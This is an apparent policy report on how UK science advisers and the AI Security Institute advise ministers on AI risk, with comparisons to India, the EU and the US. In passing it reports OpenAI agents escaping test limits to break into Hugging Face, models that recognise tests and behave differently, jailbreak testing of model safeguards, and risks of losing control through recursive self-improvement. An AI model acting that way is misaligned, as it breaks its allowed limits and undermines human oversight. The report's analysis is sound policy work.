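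Advisers can call on several groups of outside experts. Many departments have a science advisory council, and the Ministry of Defence has the Defence Science Expert Committee, whose members have security clearance. GO-Science also has teams for foresight and for assessing new technology. In 2023 McLean asked the chairs of the departmental councils to send her, with very little filtering, the risks that individual members thought the government should worry about, even if the rest of a committee found them ridiculous. This was a good way to hear early about AI dangers that most scientists dismissed, and SAGE's agreed minutes could not have done it. GO-Science has not said which risks the members raised.

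The advisory councils usually meet about four times a year. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every three months, it would double between one meeting and the next. Part-time experts can still judge an argument or question an assumption at that pace, but they can hardly keep up with the test results, since following those is full-time work for AISI's staff.

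## The AI Security Institute's direct line to the Prime Minister

By late 2026 the government's main source of advice on the dangers of advanced AI was the AI Security Institute (AISI), which did not exist when McLean became GCSA. On 29 November its directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to warn that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He read MPs part of the letter the next day.

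### From taskforce to Downing Street

According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, AISI goes back to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them. That year his government set up a taskforce on advanced AI, modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce and led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak announced its permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute.

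The AI Security Institute needed people who could test AI models themselves, and it says its research team grew to more than 30 in 2024. That year it also published its first test results, which covered cyber attacks, chemical and biological knowledge, the strength of the models' safeguards, and the models' ability to act on their own. Unlike departmental advisers, who know where to find experts, the institute hired them to work in government.

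On 14 February 2025 the institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, told Parliament in a letter that the risks might also come "from the models themselves", although the new name suggested a narrower interest in criminals and hostile states. That December, in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the aim was to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

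In April 2026, AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because it feared Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, and AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access. AISI judged Mythos substantially more capable of cyber attacks than any model it had tested before. Departmental advisers could not have produced this assessment, because they had no access to the model. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that ministers wrote to business leaders the same month to warn them about AI and cyber security.

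When Burnham broke up the science department in July 2026, he moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. The same office houses a new AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes the Taskforce's remit as transforming public services and unlocking growth, and again cites the Vaccine Taskforce as the model. So the new Taskforce mainly exists to get AI used, unlike AISI, which grew out of the 2023 taskforce and looks for dangers in AI.

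Lord Vallance, who was GCSA until 2023 and then science minister, chairs the new Taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister. The Taskforce's staff report to the Cabinet Secretary and to Narayan, who now attends Cabinet. Burnham therefore hears about AI directly from a former chief scientist, but one who now heads a programme that he has to make succeed.

### The Prime Minister's own adviser

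The GCSA advises the Prime Minister on science, but recent prime ministers have also employed a personal adviser on AI. Matt Clifford advised Sunak. Jade Leung advised Sir Keir Starmer and then Burnham while also serving as AISI's chief technology officer.

Leung's two jobs gave AISI about as direct a route to the Prime Minister as any scientific body could have. She could tell him what the testers had found without waiting for anyone to draft a submission. The drawback was that she was also the person best placed to tell him if AISI had made a mistake, and she had helped to build it. Chris Whitty's combination of posts during Covid-19 had the same strength and weakness.

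Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office promised a new AI adviser to the Prime Minister "in due course". The directors' letter in November was more formal than a conversation with Leung and left a record that others could read.

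### Testing by invitation

Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament in October 2026, that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists. In May, The Star had reported that it had roughly 100 employees, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

| Feature of AISI | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical specialists |
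| Top pay | £145,000 a year, except for senior leaders |
| Public money | £360 million, plus an unspecified share of £500 million from the latest Budget |
| Access to new models | Companies choose whether to share them before release |
| Powers | None to demand a model, delay it or ban it |
| Legal status | Part of the Prime Minister's office, without a statute of its own |

AISI's testers try to get a model to do something its makers have forbidden, such as helping with a biological weapon, and then tell the company what worked so it can fix the fault. By May 2026 they had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they had tested. They also measure what models can do. In one exercise, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours. Another team studies whether models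 recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

AI companies decide what AISI can see. AISI gets no information on how they train their leading models, and it "has no legal power to compel companies to share models", as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. The paper also judges AISI highly effective, credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and counts ten other countries that have set up similar bodies. Without a legal right of access, even an effective tester can lose its usefulness very quickly, and this nearly happened to AISI in September 2026.

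Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI that month. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Some in Britain feared that only Washington would review frontier AI from then on (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

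The explanation came two weeks later, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this was its policy "because they're American companies". The Trump administration withdrew the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph story in The Straits Times. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), Narayan is "very confident" that AISI will be able to test the newest models, but warns that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

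AISI therefore depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies. The Civil Aviation Authority could keep planes grounded during the ash crisis while it waited for evidence, but AISI cannot delay a model's release, so a company can refuse a test and release its model anyway.

### What the directors wrote

The four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, is dated Sunday 29 November. Burnham asked AISI to publish it, and it appeared the following afternoon.

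They began with AI that builds AI, telling Burnham that companies are "now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. The AI Security Institute published a *Technical primer* on the subject the same day. AI agents already write and run code and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge the results. If AI took over all of this work, each generation of models would build the next without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

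Whether progress would then accelerate sharply depends on the part of the work that AI cannot speed up. In an invented example, a company takes 12 months to build a new model, spending six on work that AI can do and six waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of computers. If AI does its share ten times faster, the total falls to 6.6 months. Even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below six. But if AI also finds ways to learn the same things from smaller experiments, the waiting shrinks too, and each better model may shrink it further. The primer therefore allows that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

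AISI had firmer figures for cyber attacks. It measures the tasks that AI can complete unaided by how long they would take a human expert. That time had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). The strongest models since then were improving faster still. Doubling every eight months is about 2.8-fold growth in a year, and doubling every five months is about 5.3-fold.

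The directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. These techniques include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and using other software to monitor it. AISI's own tests strongly support the first point, since its staff got past the safeguards of every leading model. The second point is about missing evidence, because it concerns models that nobody has built. John Major offered the lack of evidence that people could catch BSE as a reassurance in 1995, whereas De Zoete and Burnikell treated a lack of evidence as a reason to worry, which is sounder when an error could do great harm.

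Their main conclusion, about which they "remain highly uncertain", was that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", a problem SAGE also had with Covid-19 in March 2020.

A sceptical minister could make two fair complaints about this advice. "Highly uncertain" might mean one chance in twenty or an even chance, which would justify very different amounts of spending. And a warning that the proof may arrive too late can support almost any precaution, so the minister needs to know what would change AISI's mind. The primer is more helpful on the second complaint, because it discusses what evidence would let governments track AI's part in building AI. But the companies hold much of that evidence, so AISI can collect it only if they agree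 to provide it.

### Burnham's response

The Liaison Committee consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees and questions the Prime Minister a few times a year. On 30 November Burnham read it the directors' main conclusion, including its statement of their uncertainty. That was an improvement on ministers' selective quotation of the Southwood report. But his own language was firmer than the directors'. He told the MPs that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", whereas de Zoete and Burnikell had written about what could happen. He also said that it was "not all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

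The Prime Minister announced that he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), so AISI now has an obvious group of ministers to send its findings to.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would rest on four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should be kept from people who would misuse it. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

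The leaders' summit that could approve the compact is in November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. At the pace AISI reported for February 2026, the length of cyber attack that AI can complete would grow about fivefold before the summit.

The Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the previous Spending Review, but the money covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the testing of frontier AI. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, but none of the measures his office announced gave AISI a legal right to test a model.

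Burnham had also heard from the companies before he received the letter. He spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on Saturday 28 November and planned to speak to Altman within days. Sunak had met all three in 2023. Any prime minister will take their calls, and they know more about their unreleased models than AISI does. AISI is useful to Burnham because he can ask someone in his own government whether what the companies tell him is true.

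### Who advised in three emergencies

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that act on their own, got outside the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what assessment the government had made of the incident and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. MPs evidently did not know whose advice ministers had taken. AISI was the natural source, since it tests OpenAI's models. The letter does not mention a chief scientific adviser or SAGE. In October Narayan announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents.

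The cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced some of its services offline in the last full week of November. Burnham told MPs that its "speed and nature" suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That count came from reports to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public body that advises on cyber defence. The increase may partly reflect victims looking harder for signs of AI, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

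The Prime Minister's Office described an urgent investigation into the incident at the pensions department, an "expert-led" review and a check by the Cabinet Secretary of every department's defences. It did not mention the department's chief scientific adviser, the GCSA or SAGE in that account. The response plan that Chris Johnson worked on after the CrowdStrike failure was meant for this sort of event, and it would be useful to know whether officials followed it.

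In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that the Americans had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which confirmed that the discovery was valid and saw no immediate threat. The NCSC was therefore the visible British adviser, and neither SAGE nor a chief scientific adviser was prominent in public.

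The advisers may still have acted in private. McLean could have briefed Burnham on all three events, and the adviser for national security would hardly discuss a secret weakness in public. But in a pandemic or a volcanic eruption, the GCSA publicly explains the science alongside ministers, whereas ministers relied publicly on AISI and the NCSC when the emergency involved AI.

### How free is AISI to give bad news?

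Dependence on the companies is the most obvious threat to AISI's independence. AISI needs them to invite it to test their models, which gives it a reason not to offend them. It also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. Some of that secrecy is sensible, because publishing a fault can show others how to exploit it. So far, AISI does not appear to have become lenient. It publicly reported breaking the leading models' safeguards, and its directors signed a letter warning that nobody can show safety techniques will keep up. Xander Davies, who leads its simulated attacks, argues that the relationship works because companies "actually strengthen their system with us". This gives them a reason to keep inviting AISI back, though a weaker one for a company in a hurry to release a model.

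Many of AISI's staff came from the companies whose models they test. AISI could hardly do without them, since few people elsewhere know how these models work. Hogarth, now its chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, a choice he called "expensive" but right. Anthropic's value has risen more than 200-fold since the beginning of 2023, so he gave up a large gain to remove the conflict of interest.

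The remaining bias could lead AISI staff to understate or overstate the risks. Some describe their time there as a government "tour of duty", and people who expect to return to the industry may be reluctant to antagonise it. Others turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars to work at AISI. They probably believed that AI was dangerous before they ran any tests, and ministers should bear that in mind when they read AISI's warnings.

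People also move from government to AI companies. Clifford, Sunak's former adviser, took a global lobbying job with Anthropic in 2026 and planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked Narayan what checks the government had made. Clifford did not work for AISI, but he had been as close to a prime minister as any adviser on AI.

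A third concern is that AISI shares an office with the Taskforce that promotes the use of AI. The agriculture ministry that handled BSE had to protect both farmers and consumers, and scientists adjusted their advice to suit it. The parallel is imperfect because AISI is separate from the Taskforce and does not have to defend its targets. The move also put AISI's findings within reach of the people who decide how ministries use AI, and Leung now advises the Taskforce on security. Even so, Burnham wants AI to "power a new industrial revolution", and Vallance's job is to deliver that. If AISI found that the government should stop using a popular model, the finding would go to the officials with the most reason not to want to hear it.

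Narayan says the government needs its own knowledge of the risks because it "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess them. In September he called testing "good but clearly insufficient" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). In the same remarks he said that cyber attacks worried him most and that it took "significant and severe" leaps of logic to get from misbehaving models to human extinction. Two months later, AISI's directors sent Burnham a warning that gave much more weight to losing control of AI, which suggests that the institute does not just tell its minister what he already thinks.

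Finally, AISI has no statutory basis. Ministers created it, renamed it and moved it by announcement, and they could close it the same way. On the day the directors' letter appeared, AISI's website still described it as part of a department that Burnham had abolished four months earlier. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants a regulator with power to license AI developers, says the government had promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. Chief scientific advisers have no statutory basis either, but they have an established network and decades of precedent, compared with AISI's three years. AISI's best-known warning became public because the Prime Minister asked it to publish.

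### AISI and the four tests

AISI has better access to ministers than any scientific body in the earlier cases. Its directors wrote to Burnham on a Sunday and he quoted them to MPs the next day, whereas news of BSE took seven months to reach ministers. But this access depends on the Prime Minister's interest in AI, which is new. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how fast AI had risen as an issue since he took office in July. A successor less interested in AI could stop reading AISI's letters.

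It is weaker on independence, for the reasons above, and Parliament has not always been able to make up for this. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI and jobs. AISI took almost two months to respond, then offered a date during the party conference recess, when the MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", the chair wrote to de Zoete (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI is small and has to ration its time, but MPs are among the few outsiders who can ask it about what it leaves out of its public reports.

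AISI's great strength is its technical depth, but it is limited by its access. It can measure what a model does in a test, though it largely has to rely on what companies choose to tell it about how they train their models and how much of their work AI now does.

AISI coordinates well with the security agencies, but its coordination with everyone else is less certain. It works with the agencies to prepare for new threats, and in October it issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with the Cabinet Office and the NCSC. It also helped GO-Science write its scenarios. But its expertise is in AI models, not in benefit payments, hospitals or power stations. If AISI warns that AI may soon run longer cyber attacks, someone who knows the pensions department still has to work out which of its old computer systems to replace first. The CSA Network had no seat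 for the Cabinet Office in 2025, and the only obvious link at the top is Narayan, who is also a minister in the business and science department, where GO-Science sits.

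## Science advice on AI in India, the European Union and the United States

In November 2025 a committee of officials, academics and technology specialists recommended that the Indian government's chief scientist chair a group coordinating AI policy across ministries. The government set up the group five months later, with a minister as chair instead. No British government has offered the GCSA the job of chairing such a group.

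The European Union has moved further from the British model. It gave up its single chief scientist in 2014, and in 2026 it appointed a panel of AI experts whose warnings can start a formal investigation. The United States has a federal testing centre much like AISI, but its agencies' chief scientists play little visible part in AI policy.

### India's Principal Scientific Adviser

India's Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) has roughly the same role as the GCSA. The government created the post in 1999, and Ajay Kumar Sood, a physicist, took it in April 2022. He also chairs a council that advises the Prime Minister on science and technology.

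In 2023 the government asked the PSA to lead a high-level advisory group on AI. One of its subcommittees, which included the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, drafted a report on how to govern AI. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the draft and received more than 2,500 responses. In July 2025 the ministry formed a new committee under Ravindran to review them and write the final version. Three of its 11 members worked for the ministry, and two more for the IndiaAI Mission, the ministry's programme to build up the AI industry.

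*India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposed three bodies. A small, permanent AI Governance Group would coordinate policy, with the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) as its suggested chair. An expert committee would brief the group on new capabilities and risks. India's AI Safety Institute would test AI systems and send risk assessments to both the group and the committee. Under this plan, a finding about a dangerous model could have gone from the testers to the PSA, a scientist who could raise it with every ministry concerned.

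In January 2026, a white paper from the PSA's office again named the PSA as chair of the group, according to public TV. The group was meant to end "the current fragmentation in governance". In April the ministry announced a different group.

| | Suggested in November 2025 | Set up in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Governance Group | AI Governance and Economic Group |
| Chair | PSA | Ashwini Vaishnaw, electronics and IT minister |
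| PSA's place | Chair | One of eight members under the chair and vice-chair |
| Chief Economic Adviser | Not listed | Member |
| Home and foreign ministries | Members | Not listed |
| Regulators | Several, including telecoms and competition | Not listed |
| Extra duties | None | Forecast job losses; sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" |

The membership comes from Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, which reproduces the ministry's notification. The official statement in Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* described the group as giving "formal effect" to the committee's recommendations and did not mention the change of chair.

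There is a good argument for the change, because a coordinating group has to settle disputes between ministries, and a minister can do that with an authority no adviser has. Vaishnaw also runs the railways and broadcasting ministries, so he has influence in government. The PSA is still a regular member of the group, as is the Chief Economic Adviser. In Britain during Covid-19, scientists and economists had no such shared forum.

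But Vaishnaw's ministry also promotes the AI industry, so the person responsible for AI's growth now leads the group that studies its risks. The PSA can object as one of ten members, but he no longer sets the agenda. He had more influence when the government was writing principles than when it created a body to apply them.

### India's safety institute

The PSA also has no testers of his own. Vaishnaw announced the AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the institute works on a hub-and-spoke model, in which universities and companies take on projects for a small centre. It has no seat on the coordinating group, though the group's expert committee could pass on the institute's findings. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) describes the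 committee as a mix of academics, people from the technology industry and specialists in digital policy.

India has budgeted little money for this work. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, lists a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees over five years for the IndiaAI Mission (a crore is ten million). Computing power gets 4,563.36 crore, and "Safe & Trusted AI", the part that includes the institute, gets 20.46 crore. The safety budget is about one rupee in every 500, or less than £2 million, compared with AISI's £360 million. The government approved the budget in March 2024, ten months before it announced the institute, so the institute may have received more since.

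The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* appeared on 1 October 2026, 20 months after the government had announced one. The institute had apparently attracted little notice.

Ravindran and his colleagues had listed loss of control over AI among their six kinds of risk, but thought India did not need a separate AI law yet. The government's position then shifted quickly. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

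### The end of the European chief scientist

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, had a chief scientific adviser for less than three years. José Manuel Barroso, then its president, appointed Anne Glover, a biologist who had been Scotland's chief scientific adviser, and she started in January 2012. She had a small staff and advised Barroso in private.

Glover said publicly that genetically modified crops were no riskier than conventional ones, which angered environmental groups. In July 2014 Greenpeace and several other groups asked the incoming Commission president, Jean-Claude Juncker, to scrap her post. They argued that it gave one person too much influence and that outsiders could not see her advice. Scientific organisations wrote in defence of the post. Glover herself complained that Commission departments sometimes looked for evidence to fit a policy they had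 already chosen.

Juncker let the post lapse when Barroso's term ended that autumn. His office said he valued independent scientific advice but had not decided what form it should take. People disagree about whether the campaign persuaded him, and he may just have disliked an arrangement built around his predecessor. No law required him to keep the post, just as no law requires a government to keep a GCSA.

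In 2015 the Commission replaced Glover with a group of seven scientists, now called the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. Europe's academies of science review the evidence for the group, which publishes its conclusions. This answered critics' complaints about secrecy and reliance on one person, but it made the advice slower, because each topic needs a formal question, an evidence review and an agreed text. The group's 2024 advice on AI was about how researchers could make better use of the technology, and the Commission gets its expert advice on dangerous models from other sources.

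### The scientific panel

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on companies that sell general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. National authorities share the rest of the enforcement, and a scientific panel of independent experts supports both them and the AI Office (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

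In June 2025, the European Commission advertised 60 places on its AI Scientific Panel for renewable terms of 24 months (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). Candidates needed expertise in general-purpose models or in related fields such as evaluating models and reducing their risks. The members it appointed on 1 June 2026 have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and AI's effects on society, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

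Article 68 of the EU's AI Act requires members of the scientific panel to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models. Each member must publicly declare their interests, and none may take instructions from anyone in their work for the panel. The AI Office must have procedures for managing conflicts of interest. These rules are stricter than any that bind AISI by law, but they exclude many of the people who know the newest models best, who work for the companies that build them and cannot join the panel until they leave.

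### How an alert works

The panel advises on which models deserve closer supervision and how to test them. Its most unusual power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send one on either of two grounds for suspicion (European Commission, *Article 90*).

The scientific panel set up under the EU's AI Act can alert the Commission on two grounds. The first is that a model poses a concrete risk identifiable at EU level. The second is that a model belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" category, which brings extra duties such as testing for serious dangers and reporting incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add a model below that threshold if it is just as capable. Developers keep finding ways to get more from less computing, so a dangerous model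 could fall below the threshold, and the panel is well placed to notice.

An alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the company. The AI Office informs the European AI Board, where the member states are represented, and can then demand documents, test the model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. A company that refuses may be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

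The Commission does not have to do any of this, and it can decide that an alert is mistaken. But the panel can send a reasoned warning to officials with the power to act on it, which neither AISI nor a chief scientific adviser can do.

However, the Commission appointed the panel late. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission's full powers to enforce them did not start until August 2026. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during those 12 months. The Commission did not appoint anyone until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten months. The EU still had no panel to consult when AISI published its tests of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026.

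It is unclear whether the panel has sent an alert since June. Article 90 does not require the panel or the Commission to tell the public, so an alert could be under assessment in private. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the system is working or the members are still learning how to use it.

### American chief scientists

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Congress created in 1976, advises the President on science. It had no Senate-confirmed director for the first two years of Donald Trump's first term. His successor, Joe Biden, gave the director a place in the Cabinet. In 2025 the Senate confirmed Trump's choice for director, Michael Kratsios, a technology official who had worked for Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

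Some US federal agencies also have chief scientists, but they have no weekly meeting like the CSA Network's. Several have lost their posts after a change of administration or a dispute. In 2020 the weather and oceans agency, NOAA, replaced its acting chief scientist, Craig McLean, soon after he asked new political staff to respect its scientific integrity policy. In March 2025 NASA closed the office of its chief scientist, the climate scientist Katherine Calvin, and dismissed her.

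Chief scientists at US agencies mostly work on subjects such as climate, food or space. Since 2024 agencies have also had chief AI officers, a role that Trump's budget office kept in 2025. Their main job is to speed up their agency's own use of AI and manage the risks of that use. This resembles the work of the British Government Chief Scientific Adviser's group on generative AI tools, and differs from warning a president that a new model is dangerous.

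### The federal testing centre

The best evidence on dangerous models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its own institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the US institute its current name and told it to concentrate on national security and on helping American companies.

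OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the centre test their models. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* summarises similar agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. The centre can test models before and after release. ExecutiveGov reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. With only the public version, testers cannot easily tell whether a model lacks information about nerve agents, for example, or whether its safeguards are withholding it.

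Agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together evaluators from across the government. When it began in November 2024, its members included the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce is useful because a software tester cannot tell whether a model's advice on enriching uranium would work, and may not be allowed to see the information needed to check it. The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has people who can judge the advice and are allowed to see that information. The 2026 agreements also allow tests in classified settings, so the agencies' specialists can use classified information in them.

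White House interest rose sharply that spring. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change from the administration's earlier preference for fast innovation without guardrails, and reported that officials were considering whether to require clearance for new models before their release. The Miami Herald linked the interest to Mythos. By September the White House was asking companies to let American officials test new models before AISI did.

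The centre supplies much of the evidence, while the President's political staff decide what to do about it. The agreements are voluntary, as in Britain. The administration had the 2024 agreements renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI plan, so a future commerce secretary could presumably narrow them again. The centre's advice must go through the Commerce Department to reach the President, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it does.

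### Applying the four tests

| Test | India | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to ministers | Chief scientist sits on the ministers' AI group | Panel can alert the AI Office, but has no formal line to the Commission's president | Testing centre reports through the Commerce Department |
| Independence | Minister who promotes AI chairs the group | Members independent of AI companies, with public declarations | Ministers renamed the centre and had its agreements rewritten |
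| Technical depth | Very small safety budget | 60 specialists, who advise part-time | More than 40 evaluations, some on models without safeguards |
| Coordination | One group for all ministries, but no seat for the safety institute | Panel advises both the AI Office and national authorities | Agency specialists join the tests |
| Main drawback so far | Chief scientist lost the chair | Ten months without a panel | Posts and priorities change with the administration |

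Britain has no equivalent of the European alert. When AISI's directors warned Burnham about losing control of AI, the response depended on his interest. A European alert gives officials a legal reason to open a case even if their political leaders would prefer not to, though the officials can still decline.

The American taskforce also goes further than Britain's public arrangements, which don't appear to include a standing group through which specialists from, say, the health or transport department join AISI's tests. India has taken a smaller step by giving its chief scientist and chief economist permanent places on its main ministerial group for AI. Burnham could do the same with his new Cabinet committee.

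Most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States and will usually give the White House a model on request, an advantage that is harder to copy than America's others. The EU relies instead on the size of its market, since a company that defies the AI Office risks losing 450 million customers. Britain has a much smaller market and only one of the leading laboratories, Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company.

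## Ways to connect departmental advisers with AI specialists

A warning from the AI Security Institute (AISI) can reach the Prime Minister within a day, but ministries would have to act on it in hospitals, police forces and laboratories. Each ministry's chief scientific adviser (CSA) could work out what the warning means in those settings. Recent proposals for AI emergencies mostly concern AI companies, AISI and ministers' legal powers, and seldom mention CSAs. The Institute for Government published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* in December 2026, a sign that AI has become a question about how Whitehall works.

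### Should advisers take this on?

AI causes harm inside particular services, which is a good reason to involve the people who know them. On 2 December 2026, shortly after the cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). Whether this is good advice depends on how fast banks can restore their systems and whether people living on benefits can easily get another account. The Treasury and the DWP know more about both questions than people who test AI models.

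A department's ordinary officials should explain its systems to AISI on routine matters. But officials who built a service have a motive to believe it is robust. The adviser has a formal duty to question them and can take an unwelcome answer to the minister.

The advisers' main handicap is a lack of evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The physician Céline Gounder stressed that the company had blocked these conversations voluntarily and that there were no legal guardrails against such use (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). No adviser in a ministry could have discovered the cases, and AISI probably could not have either, since it tests models and does not read customers' conversations. This is a stronger reason to make companies report what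 they find than to leave advisers out, because an adviser can use evidence that somebody else has found.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date within months. Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments kept her up at night. Even AISI's tests tend to lag behind the models' spread into companies and government agencies, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, an interview with former AISI adviser Peter Wallich. A scientist with a whole ministry to advise would fall further behind. However, much of what a ministry needs to know changes slowly, such as the number of intensive care beds, the age of the benefits computers and the time it takes to buy a vaccine.

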